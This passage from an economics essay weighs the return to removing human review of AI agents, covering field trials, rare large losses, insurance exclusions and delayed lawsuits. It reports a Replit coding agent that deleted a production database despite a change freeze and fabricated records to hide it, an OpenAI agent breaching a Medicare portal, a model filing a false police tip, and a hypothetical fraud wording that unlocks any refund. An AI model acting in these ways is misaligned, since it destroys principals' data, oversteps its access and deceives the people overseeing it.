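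The results for loans just below the limit also depended heavily on the length of the trial. After 12 months, the software's extra advantage in default rates was 0.4 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. It grew to 4.3 points after 24 months and 8 points after 36. A lender that stopped measuring after a year would have concluded that its underwriters were doing no harm on these loans.

The profit figure calls for some caution for two reasons. First, it measures profit per loan made, not per application. Underwriters who offer lower rates may win more loans, so the lender's total profit could change by more or less than 10%. Second, many loans were still running when Jansen and colleagues measured profit, so they used a statistical model to predict how many would default. The second problem seems minor, since the advantage was 2.5 points among the 18,887 loans with complete histories.

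### More or less say over a machine's advice

Other trials kept people in every group and varied how much control they had. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trial with Credit2B, a credit-scoring company on whose advisory board Costello sat. Its clients are suppliers that let their customers pay later, and its software recommends a credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, a random half of 428 suppliers got an on-screen slider to adjust the recommended limit based on what they knew about the customer. The other half saw only the software's recommendation and still made their own lending decisions, but many had internal rules that discouraged departing from it.

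Suppliers who had the slider increased their departures from the recommended limit by 18% more than those who didn't. Over the next three months, their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores also improved more. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from customers that were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For customers the software had more information about, human judgement made no detectable difference.

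When several suppliers were competing for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but received more orders afterwards. Measuring only credit risk would have made human judgement look harmful in these cases. It may have been profitable, but finding out would require comparing the margin on the extra orders with the losses from the extra defaults, and three months is too short to see most of the defaults. A firm testing the removal of review could likewise undervalue its reviewers if it judged them by error rates alone, because they may be giving up some accuracy to keep a customer.

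How people review can matter as well as whether they do. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers decided more accurately when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. A firm that compares removing review with inattentive review may overlook the cheaper improvement of giving its reviewers better instructions.

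The closest recent attempt to vary human involvement itself is *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). Working with a large European savings bank, the researchers produced investment advice from an AI alone and from an AI and a human together, and tested whether the human's involvement benefited customers. This is close to the right comparison, but it concerns the benefit to customers, not to the bank. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned human review of an AI's decisions and measured the effect on the firm's profit.

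### Trials with company outcomes

Some trials measure whole-company performance, but they vary something other than review. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, Kim, Kim and Koning gave some of the firms information about how others had reorganised their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the firms without the information, while their demand for labour stayed the same.

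For measuring review, the most useful feature of this trial is that it randomised whole firms. This captures everything that AI does inside a firm, including side effects on work that nobody thought to measure. But firms differ enormously. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth, only about 50 of the 515 firms, so a few companies could move the average a great deal. A trial that removed review at 515 firms would have the same problem with losses, and the problem would be worse if losses were rare.

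The experiment also can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of removing review. A startup that found new uses for AI in product development might have had people check every result. And revenue is only part of profit. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026), which covers field experiments at an online retailer, also looks at revenue, measuring how it changed when generative AI was added to seven workflows. A sale counts towards revenue at once, but a return or complaint caused by a wrong answer may arrive weeks later, so revenue is likely to overstate the benefit of removing review.

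The trial closest to the refund desk took place at Alibaba, whose customer service staff handle refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by chat. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 employees with less than a year in the job, who dealt with 2.56 million chats over four weeks in early 2024. A random 49% got an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. They could send the draft, edit it or ignore it, and they used it in about a fifth of chats. When they used it, they sent it unchanged roughly three times as often as they edited it.

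Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change. Among the fifth of employees who previously had the best ratings, ratings fell and more customers came back.

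People still decided what to send, so this too is a trial of assistance. It suggests that satisfaction scores can mislead, because customers can be happier without having their problems solved more often. A customer who receives a refund they weren't owed will presumably be very satisfied. Only about 15% of chats received a rating. A retailer that dropped review and tracked satisfaction scores could easily miss an increase in overpayments.

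Ni and colleagues also had to distinguish access from use, because random assignment determined who had the assistant but not who relied on it. A trial of human review would have the same problem. A firm can send a random half of its refunds to a reviewer, but it can't ensure that the reviewer reads them. Comparing the two halves would show the return to dropping the review requirement, which a firm needs to know when deciding whether to drop it, but would probably understate how much a careful reviewer could prevent.

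### When the comparison group disappears

All of these designs need some people to keep working the old way, and they may refuse. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, ran into this problem with software developers. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI.

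METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks.

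Developers from the first experiment now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones for which people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, so AI isn't the only reason for the refusals. But the experiment did become harder to run as the tools became more popular, and paying more would solve only part of the problem.

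Alibaba gave its assistant to every employee the day after its trial ended, so nobody can now compare the two groups over a year. Firms that remove human review could lose their comparison group in the same way. Managers used to instant refunds may also resist sending a random half of them back to a queue for human review.

If managers can choose which cases enter the trial, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the refund desk's managers agree to test review on damage claims but exclude lost parcels, insisting that reviewing them is a waste of time. The trial would find a gain of $0.22 per refund, although the average over all refunds is $0.94. If the managers were instead nervous about damage claims and let only lost parcels go unreviewed, the trial would find a gain of $1.66. METR's experiment had the first problem, but a firm could have either.

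A firm that has removed human review can send cases back to reviewers more easily than it can restore the reviewers' skills. Those who could spot a faked photograph of a broken vase may have left, or may have spent two years answering phones. If the firm recruits new reviewers for a trial and they catch 20% of errors where the old team caught 60%, it will measure a gain from removing review of $1.58 per refund instead of $0.94. The trial would correctly compare no review with the review the firm can now provide, but it would overstate what the firm gained by its original decision. No published trial documents this happening to a firm's reviewers, though the Zhejiang lender had to hire new officers when it wanted human decisions again.

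A firm can avoid much of this by starting the trial before it removes review, although that is when it has the least reason to think it needs one. At that point it still has a working team and managers who regard review as normal.

### Interference and reviewers who change

Even with a willing comparison group, a trial can mislead if what happens to one group affects the other. Statisticians call this interference. At the refund desk, sending out half the refunds unreviewed leaves the reviewers with half as many to read. If they use the time to read more carefully, their catch rate might rise from 60% to 80%, and the loss they prevent would rise from $0.96 to $1.28 per refund. The firm would then be comparing no review with better review than it had before the trial.

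Interference can also hide losses. A dishonest customer may not risk a false claim that has an even chance of being reviewed. Once the firm removes review altogether, that customer may make the claim and tell others. A trial that still reviews half of refunds could therefore greatly understate the false claims the firm would face afterwards, however many refunds it includes.

Jabarian and Henkel's trial probably had some interference between applicants in waiting times but little in offers. The same recruiters reviewed AI interviews and human ones, so the delay after an AI interview may depend on how many such interviews the company runs at once. Applicants didn't compete for offers in the same way, because the company's clients always needed more staff and recruiters judged each applicant against a fixed standard.

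Randomising larger units can limit spillover between the groups being compared. Alibaba randomised employees rather than individual chats, which was sensible because each employee typically had between two and three chats open at once. Among the best employees, using the assistant was associated with longer absences from a customer's chat while they dealt with other customers. A trial that randomised chats would have put some of those other customers in the comparison group. A retailer could remove review in some countries and keep it in others, so that customers and reviewers in one group had little contact with the other. But it would then have perhaps a dozen countries to compare instead of a million refunds, and only a large effect would be distinguishable from the ordinary differences between countries.

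Reviewers also change as they get used to an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 had dealt with this. They divide the effect of such advice at a given time into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

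The overall effect is the difference between people who have had the advice all along and people who have never had it. The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets the advice. The habituation effect is the further change from having had it on every earlier decision. It can be negative, such as when people stop checking advice that is usually right, or positive if they learn when to distrust it. A short trial mostly measures the immediate effect.

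Suppose the refund desk's reviewers catch 60% of the agent's errors in their first month with it but only 40% after a year. A one-month trial would put the gain from removing review at $0.94 per refund. By the end of the year, the gain would be $1.26, because the reviewers would be catching fewer errors. If they instead learned the agent's weaknesses and caught 80% of its errors, the gain would fall to $0.62.

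When an experiment randomly switches an algorithm's advice on and off from one decision to the next, the advice can also affect decisions made without it. A doctor who sees the advice for half of their patients brings the resulting habits to the other half, so the comparison group no longer shows what doctors without the algorithm would do. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates whether people come to trust the advice too much, grow tired of its alerts or gradually learn when to rely on it. They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the advice after long use with people who never had it. A firm that wanted to know whether its former reviewers could still do the job unaided would need to measure something similar, which would require some reviewers who had never worked with the AI.

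## Rare, large losses that average returns miss

Even a well-run trial at the refund desk could give the wrong answer, because the most expensive kind of mistake may not happen during the trial. The estimate of $940,000 a year counts only ordinary errors, which cost $80 each. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that fraudsters discover wording that makes the agent grant any refund they ask for. Without review, they would collect $20 million over a holiday weekend before anyone noticed, whereas an employee reviewing refunds would see the strange claims within the first hour and switch the agent off.

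The expected cost of this tail loss is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million a year. That turns the firm's $940,000 annual gain from removing review into an average loss of $60,000 a year. But in any one year, 95% of firms in this position would see only the gain.

Even a study of many firms can miss a rare, large loss. If 20 firms remove review and each independently has a 5% chance of such a loss in a year, the chance that none of them has one that year is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

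| Firms that suffer the loss | Probability | Average return per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | +$940,000 |
| 1 | 37.7% | −$60,000 |
| 2 | 18.9% | −$1,060,000 |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | −$2,060,000 or worse |

A researcher who averaged the 20 results would get the right answer only if exactly one firm suffered the loss. The average would have the wrong sign more than a third of the time, and about a quarter of the time it would make removing review look far worse than it is.

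A single firm has a 60% chance of going ten years without the loss. By then it would have saved $9.4 million, and the managers who removed review would probably have moved on to other jobs.

### How many quiet years are enough

A firm breaks even on removing review if the chance of the $20 million loss is 4.7% a year, or 4.7 in 100 million decisions. A firm with a clean record can calculate how long that record must be before it can reasonably conclude that its risk is below that level.

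If each decision has a chance p of causing the loss, the chance of n decisions without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3/q audits that *Counting the Bandages* recommends follow the same arithmetic. Setting 3/n equal to 4.7 in 100 million gives about 64 million decisions without a loss, or about 64 years at a million refunds a year.

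Safe firms would often fail this test too. If the true chance of the loss were only 1% a year, removing review would clearly be profitable, but the firm would still have only a 53% chance of going 64 years without the loss.

Even 64 million decisions is probably too few, because the calculation treats each refund as an independent test of the agent. The fraudsters need only one weakness, and handling ten times as many refunds with the same agent doesn't give a retailer ten independent chances to learn whether it exists. The number of years or agent versions may be a better measure of experience.

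Agent versions change too quickly for any firm to collect decades of experience with one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months.

### Measuring a small effect in volatile profits

Advertisers have a milder form of the same problem. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on advertising. The experiments randomly assigned who could see the ads, and most campaigns reached hundreds of thousands of people or more.

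A typical campaign cost $0.14 per person. If the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit, the ads must raise sales by $0.35 per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales over the period were $7 per person, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread around that average, was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

Lewis and Rao show how clearly an effect would stand out from this variation:

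t = √(N/2) × (effect / standard deviation),

where N is the number of people in each group. A t of about 3 gives an experiment roughly a 91% chance of detecting the effect. With a million people in each group, the $0.35 effect gives a t of 3.30. With 100,000 in each group, t is only 1.04, and the experiment would miss this quite profitable campaign about three times in four.

Only three of the 25 advertising experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is more than 100 percentage points wide.

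Lewis worked at Google and Rao at Microsoft, and they had done much of the research at Yahoo. All three companies sell advertising, so the finding that many customers can't tell whether it pays was inconvenient for the companies. Lewis and Rao caution that the results may not apply to small firms or new products.

The cost of the refund desk's ordinary errors is much easier to measure than the return on advertising. If every uncaught error costs exactly $80, the standard deviation of the cost per refund is about $9.40, based on the average of the variances of the reviewed and unreviewed groups. The gain of $0.94 per refund is a tenth of that, so fairly few refunds are enough to measure it. The tail loss averages a similar amount, $1 per refund, but its standard deviation among unreviewed refunds is almost $4,500.

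| Effect of removing review | Size per refund | Refunds needed in each group for t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before the tail loss | +$0.94 | 1,800 |
| Tail loss | −$1.00 | 180 million |
| Overall return | −$0.06 | 50 billion |

The 180 million unreviewed refunds would produce nine of the $20 million losses on average. A month-long trial with 40,000 refunds in each group would measure the ordinary gain precisely, with a t-statistic of about 14, but would almost certainly miss the tail loss. That precision could mislead managers, because a narrow confidence interval around $0.94 reflects only the kinds of loss that occurred during the trial.

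### Averages under heavy tails

In the refund desk example, the size of the rare, large loss is known. Real losses vary in size, and some kinds are heavy-tailed, meaning that their average depends mostly on a few extreme events.

Suppose every serious loss costs at least $1 million, and the chance of a loss exceeding x million dollars is 1/x^1.1. Half the losses are then below $1.9 million, but the average is $11 million. The largest 1% of losses account for about two thirds of the total cost.

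A sample of ten of these losses has nearly an even chance of including none above the true average. The average of a small sample is therefore usually too low, and occasionally far too high. Halving the typical error in the average takes about 2,000 times as much data for these losses, compared with four times as much for ordinary data. If the exponent were 1 instead of 1.1, the true average would be infinite, and the sample average would tend to keep rising as more losses were added.

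Nobody knows the exponent for losses from AI agents, or whether this is the right formula. The example mainly shows that two firms with similar experience can have very different risks.

A firm's owners can't lose more than the firm is worth. If the retailer is worth $15 million, the $20 million fraud costs its owners $15 million, and their expected cost is $750,000 a year. Removing review then gains them an expected $190,000 a year, while suppliers and lenders bear the other $5 million if the fraud happens. A firm close to bankruptcy has the least reason to worry about rare, large losses, and it may also need the savings most.

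### What is known about losses from AI agents

Some evidence suggests that AI systems are causing fewer incidents relative to how much people use them. Trout and colleagues combined public incident databases, litigation records and AI companies' disclosures into an index of incidents, and compared it with an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year. Over the period, the number of incidents roughly quadrupled, but incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

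The researchers warn that the data is noisy, covers a short period and combines very different kinds of incident. A more basic problem for measuring rare, large losses is that an index of incidents gives little information about their cost. Incidents per use could fall by 80% while the average loss rose, if the remaining incidents were much more expensive.

Trout and colleagues suspect that the worst losses are growing. Their first example is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022. Their next is from 2025, when the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements in its AI search summaries. Wolf River is seeking at least $110 million, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Trout and colleagues also cite the growing number of families who have since brought wrongful death suits against AI companies.

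These examples are weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier. The largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses, even if their distribution stays the same. Under the formula above, with an exponent of 1.1, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest about 3.5 times as expensive. A company may also end up paying less than the sum claimed in court. Most of the examples involve answers from public chatbots or search engines, and a company could hardly have had a person approve each one.

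Losses from agents that act in a company's own systems are more like those at the refund desk. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from Replit, a software company, that deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then fabricated about 4,000 records to hide the damage. A person asked to approve the deletion would probably have refused, so the case suggests that review can prevent severe losses. But we can't tell from one case how often such losses occur or what they usually cost.

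Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which underwrites AI risk. His co-authors come from insurers, the insurance broker Aon, AI companies and universities. The company benefits if firms think the risk is serious enough to insure and insurers think it is manageable. The good news about incidents per use and the bad news about severity both suit the company's interests, though that doesn't make either wrong.

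Academic researchers have little more data. Without claims histories, Xu and colleagues used 31 public cases to estimate how much an agent's mistake might cost in dollars. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) also finds that public loss data is limited. Of six representative events on his timeline, only the Air Canada ruling awarded compensation for something an AI system did. The others include a demonstration of an AI worm, a set of enforcement actions and a test by an AI developer. Zhu points out that insurers used scenarios and stress tests to begin covering cyberattacks before they had long claims records. Insurers can set a price this way, but it depends heavily on the choice of scenarios.

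### What insurers' exclusions reveal

Insurers have more reason than most to estimate rare, large losses carefully, and in 2026 many of them prepared to stop covering AI. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injury and damage. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, while the narrower ones exclude only some of these.

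More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI but doesn't show that it has. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

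Exclusions are also appearing in other kinds of policy. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by Fenwick, a law firm that advises policyholders, reports that in policies covering directors and employment disputes, several insurers have added "absolute" exclusions for claims arising from any use of AI. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reported that in October, brokers were urging businesses to check their policies. But Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes some insurers in Britain explicitly writing AI cover into their policies.

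Insurers may have adopted the American exclusions because they don't know what to charge, not necessarily because they expect enormous losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, emphasises how little loss history they have and the danger that one faulty system produces thousands of identical claims. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, points to very large possible losses, large average losses, and insurers' poor information about their customers' AI. An insurer in that position might well exclude a risk that later proves small.

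John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has a reason to oppose broad exclusions. But even a low count from a neutral source would still be weak evidence that the risk is small, because a heavy-tailed risk also produces few claims in most years, and lawsuits are slow.

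Nearly everyone who writes about this market has a stake in it. Fenwick's clients want coverage, brokers want to sell it, and Verisk wants insurers to use its forms. CSIS sells no insurance, but it argues for a government backstop for catastrophic AI losses, and that argument is stronger if private insurers can't cover them.

Insurance exclusions matter to a firm deciding whether to keep review, even if nobody knows the true risk. Suppose the refund desk's fraud insurance covers all but the first $1 million of the loss. The expected tail cost to the firm is then $50,000 a year, and removing review gains it $890,000, before any rise in premiums. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, the gain becomes a loss of $60,000, even though the agent and the fraudsters have not changed.

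The standard general liability exclusions wouldn't have this effect, because general liability insurance covers claims by other people, not a retailer's own overpayments. For losses at the refund desk, the retailer would more likely depend on crime insurance. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, include crime policies among those that may cover AI losses without mentioning AI. Their survey relies on insurers' public statements, and they warn that a court or an insurer might read the contract itself differently. The retailer may therefore not know whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

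The firm could buy specialist AI insurance instead. CSIS puts the limits on such policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would cover the refund desk's loss but not a much larger one.

### When many firms share a model

Insurance normally works because different customers have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the refund desk, each with an independent 5% chance a year of a $20 million loss. The insurer can expect about 50 losses a year, costing $1 billion, and in most years the number will be between 36 and 64. It can charge each firm $1 million a year plus a margin and be fairly confident that it can pay its claims.

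Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same underlying model, and the fraudsters' wording works on them all. Each firm still has a 5% chance of the loss, and the average cost is still $1 billion a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $20 billion in the other.

Xu and colleagues express this as a formula. If a shared failure occurs with probability q, then as the number of firms grows, the variance of the average loss per firm approaches

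q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)².

The formula doesn't include the number of firms, so insuring more of them can't reduce the variance below this level. With the figures above, the standard deviation of the average loss per firm is about $4.4 million. If losses were independent across 1,000 firms, it would be about $138,000.

Shared models also weaken the statistical evidence. Watching 20 independent firms for a year provides 20 firm-years of experience, but if all 20 would fail together, it provides roughly one. If each firm has a 5% annual chance of a large loss, the chance of seeing no loss rises from 36% to 95%. A researcher could therefore collect data from hundreds of firms that share a model, find no large losses, and learn little more than any one firm could from its own record.

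How common this problem is depends on how similar firms' systems are. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply about 80% of the market for the underlying models. An error by one of them could reach thousands of businesses at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew the update a week later.

The same report gives two reasons why failures might be less correlated than the market shares suggest. Each company offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup from another supplier. The backup seems much more useful against outages than against bad decisions. Software can switch immediately when a model stops responding, but a model that starts granting fraudulent refunds appears to be working normally, so nobody has a reason to switch.

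Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. They assess AI risks against six conditions for insurability, one of which is that losses are independent, and argue that most other difficulties are familiar ones in a new form. CSIS makes a similar argument and compares a shared failure to terrorism or a pandemic.

These publications are less independent than they look. Kevin Kalinich of Aon co-wrote the report by Trout and colleagues, while Leung and colleagues and CSIS both quote him. He also makes the argument in Reinsurance News, saying that insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools". Aon, like Marsh, is a broker. The mathematics is sound whoever presents it, but fewer people have separately looked for evidence of correlated AI losses than the number of publications suggests.

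### Knight Capital and Citibank

The best-documented example of a rare, large loss from unattended automation predates today's AI agents. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock markets, found in 2013 that a technician had failed to copy new trading software to one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server sent millions of orders into the market while processing 212 customer orders. Knight needed emergency funding within days of the loss, and a competitor acquired it in 2013.

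Knight's loss shows how large a loss can become before people react, but it only partly supports human review. The system sent about 1,500 orders a second, so nobody could have approved them individually. A second technician checking the installation or an automatic limit on the firm's total position might have prevented the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. When staff stepped in, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

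Citibank made an error of similar size on a payment that people had approved. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them almost $900 million of its own money instead. The bank required one person to enter such a payment, a second to check it and a third to give final approval. All three believed they had set the software to keep the loan principal inside the bank, but they had filled in only one of the three fields this required.

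If two checkers each catch 90% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. When Citibank paid lenders by mistake, the checkers had misunderstood the software in the same way as the person who entered the payment, so their approval added almost no protection. Some lenders returned the money quickly, but others kept about $500 million until an appeal court ruled in the bank's favour in 2022. The bank therefore lost far less than it had mistakenly paid, for reasons unrelated to the review.

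These two cases can't show whether automation or human approval is more dangerous. People remember them because they were extreme, and there is no count of the days when similar systems worked.

### How much review changes the tail

For the refund desk, the return to removing review depends on how much the removal raises the chance of the tail loss:

gain = $940,000 − (chance without review − chance with review) × $20 million.

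The original figures are based on review reducing the chance of fraud from 5% to zero, in which case removing it loses the firm $60,000 a year. If reviewers miss enough fraud to leave a 3% chance, removing them gains the firm $540,000. If the chance is 8% without review and 1% with it, removing review loses the firm $460,000. Firms in these three situations could have identical accounts for years.

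Managers who have removed review and seen nothing go wrong are likely to underestimate the chance of a loss without review. People who argue from disasters are likely to assume too readily that a reviewer would have prevented them. The Citibank payment and the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe are both good reasons to doubt that assumption.

The rate at which reviewers catch ordinary errors is a poor guide to how well they prevent rare, large losses. If they have an independent 60% chance of spotting each fraudulent refund, the chance that they miss ten in a row is about 1 in 10,000, so even mediocre reviewers could stop a fraud that requires thousands of refunds. They get only one chance to stop a single irreversible payment, like Citibank's. They might also repeatedly miss fraudulent refunds for the same reason, for instance because the agent attaches a convincing explanation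 to each claim.

Xu and colleagues estimate that, on their coding-agent runs, their control rule cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. But their model assumes what share of a loss each control prevents, so the result can't show whether human reviewers would stop disasters in practice. No one appears to have published a measurement of that for AI agents.

A firm should also compare review with cheaper protection. Suppose the refund desk replaces its reviewers with a daily audit of 2% of refunds, which costs about $30,000 a year. The audit can't stop the first fraudulent payments, but if someone carries it out over the holiday weekend, it might reveal the fraud soon enough to limit the loss to $2 million. The expected tail cost would then be $100,000 a year, and the firm would gain $810,000 by making the change.

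## Legal and reputational costs that arrive late

Some losses from removing human review take years to reach the accounts, unlike a refund fraud over a holiday weekend, which is visible by Monday. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses refunds more often in some neighbourhoods than in others. No single customer can see the pattern, so it may take a year for anyone to suspect it, another year for a lawyer to bring a claim, and several more for a court to decide what the retailer owes.

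A late cost of this kind involves three delays: from the decision to its discovery, from discovery to a claim, and from the claim to payment. The firm has the most control over the first, which it can shorten by auditing refunds more often. The later delays can depend on courts, which the firm can't speed up.

### From decision to discovery

In 2026, two AI developers each took nearly three months to tell outsiders about something their models had done. On June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, it emailed the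 responsible agency's address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Australia's prime minister said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but the government set up a taskforce and now has a stronger case for an AI safety law in 2027. Firms that never removed review would also have to pay to comply with such a law.

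The second case involved Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

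Neither developer had dropped reviewers from a routine business process to save money, and neither case has a published cost, so the cases are evidence only about timing. Even so, both companies specialise in this technology and presumably kept detailed logs, so a retailer with fewer security staff could easily take longer.

A reviewer who had to approve the form would have seen the false tip before it went out. Removing review therefore lets more errors through and delays their discovery, and a systematic error repeats until someone finds it. If a faulty rule made the refund agent wrong in an extra 1% of cases, it would cause about 2,200 errors in 81 days. At $80 each, those errors would cost the firm about $178,000 before anyone discovered the fault.

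Some errors are never discovered. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed when the insurer refused further care, and that about 90% of appeals succeeded (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*). At those rates, the insurer would have received about two appeals for every 1,000 refusals and lost one or two of them.

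That record is compatible with almost any error rate. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be applied to those who didn't. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also reports that patients in all private Medicare plans appealed about 12% of 3.2 million refusals in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Insurers therefore reversed roughly a tenth of their refusals, and nobody tested the 88% that patients didn't appeal.

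### Two lawsuits over automated decisions

The later delays can be much longer. Derek Mobley says that from 2018 he applied without success for 80 to 100 jobs through Workday software that employers use to screen applicants. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), he complained to the federal employment discrimination agency in June 2021, and it dismissed his complaint in November 2022. He then sued Workday.

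The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth suit is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for almost a year of further care until he died.

| Stage | Workday | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest relevant decisions | 2018, Mobley's first applications | July 2019, first use of nH Predict |
| Lawsuit | February 21, 2023 | November 14, 2023 |
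| Judge lets part of the case proceed | July 12, 2024 | February 13, 2025 |
| Main ruling since then | May 16, 2025: other applicants may join the age claim provisionally | March 9, 2026: UnitedHealth must hand over internal records |
| Position in late 2026 | More than 15,000 people have joined, and Workday wants the group broken up | Plaintiffs are preparing to request a class action |
| Next major date | Hearing on March 9, 2027 | Ready for trial around December 6, 2027 |
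| Damages paid | None | None |

The Workday rulings come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and the latest filings from Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The dates of the UnitedHealth filing and first ruling come from Clough's *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (2025). The UnitedHealth trial date comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), and the trial may well be delayed. In September, the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence, extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

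Both companies deny that software replaced human judgement. Workday says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says that physicians decide what care is necessary. If they are right, the costs of these lawsuits came from using AI with human review, not from removing it. The suits show how slowly such costs arrive, but not yet how large they are or who caused them.

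A lawsuit also costs money long before a court awards any damages. UnitedHealth's lawyers asked for more time because they were collecting records "going back nearly nine years", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. A firm will probably record the cost of that work under legal expenses and not connect it with the wages it saved on reviewers.

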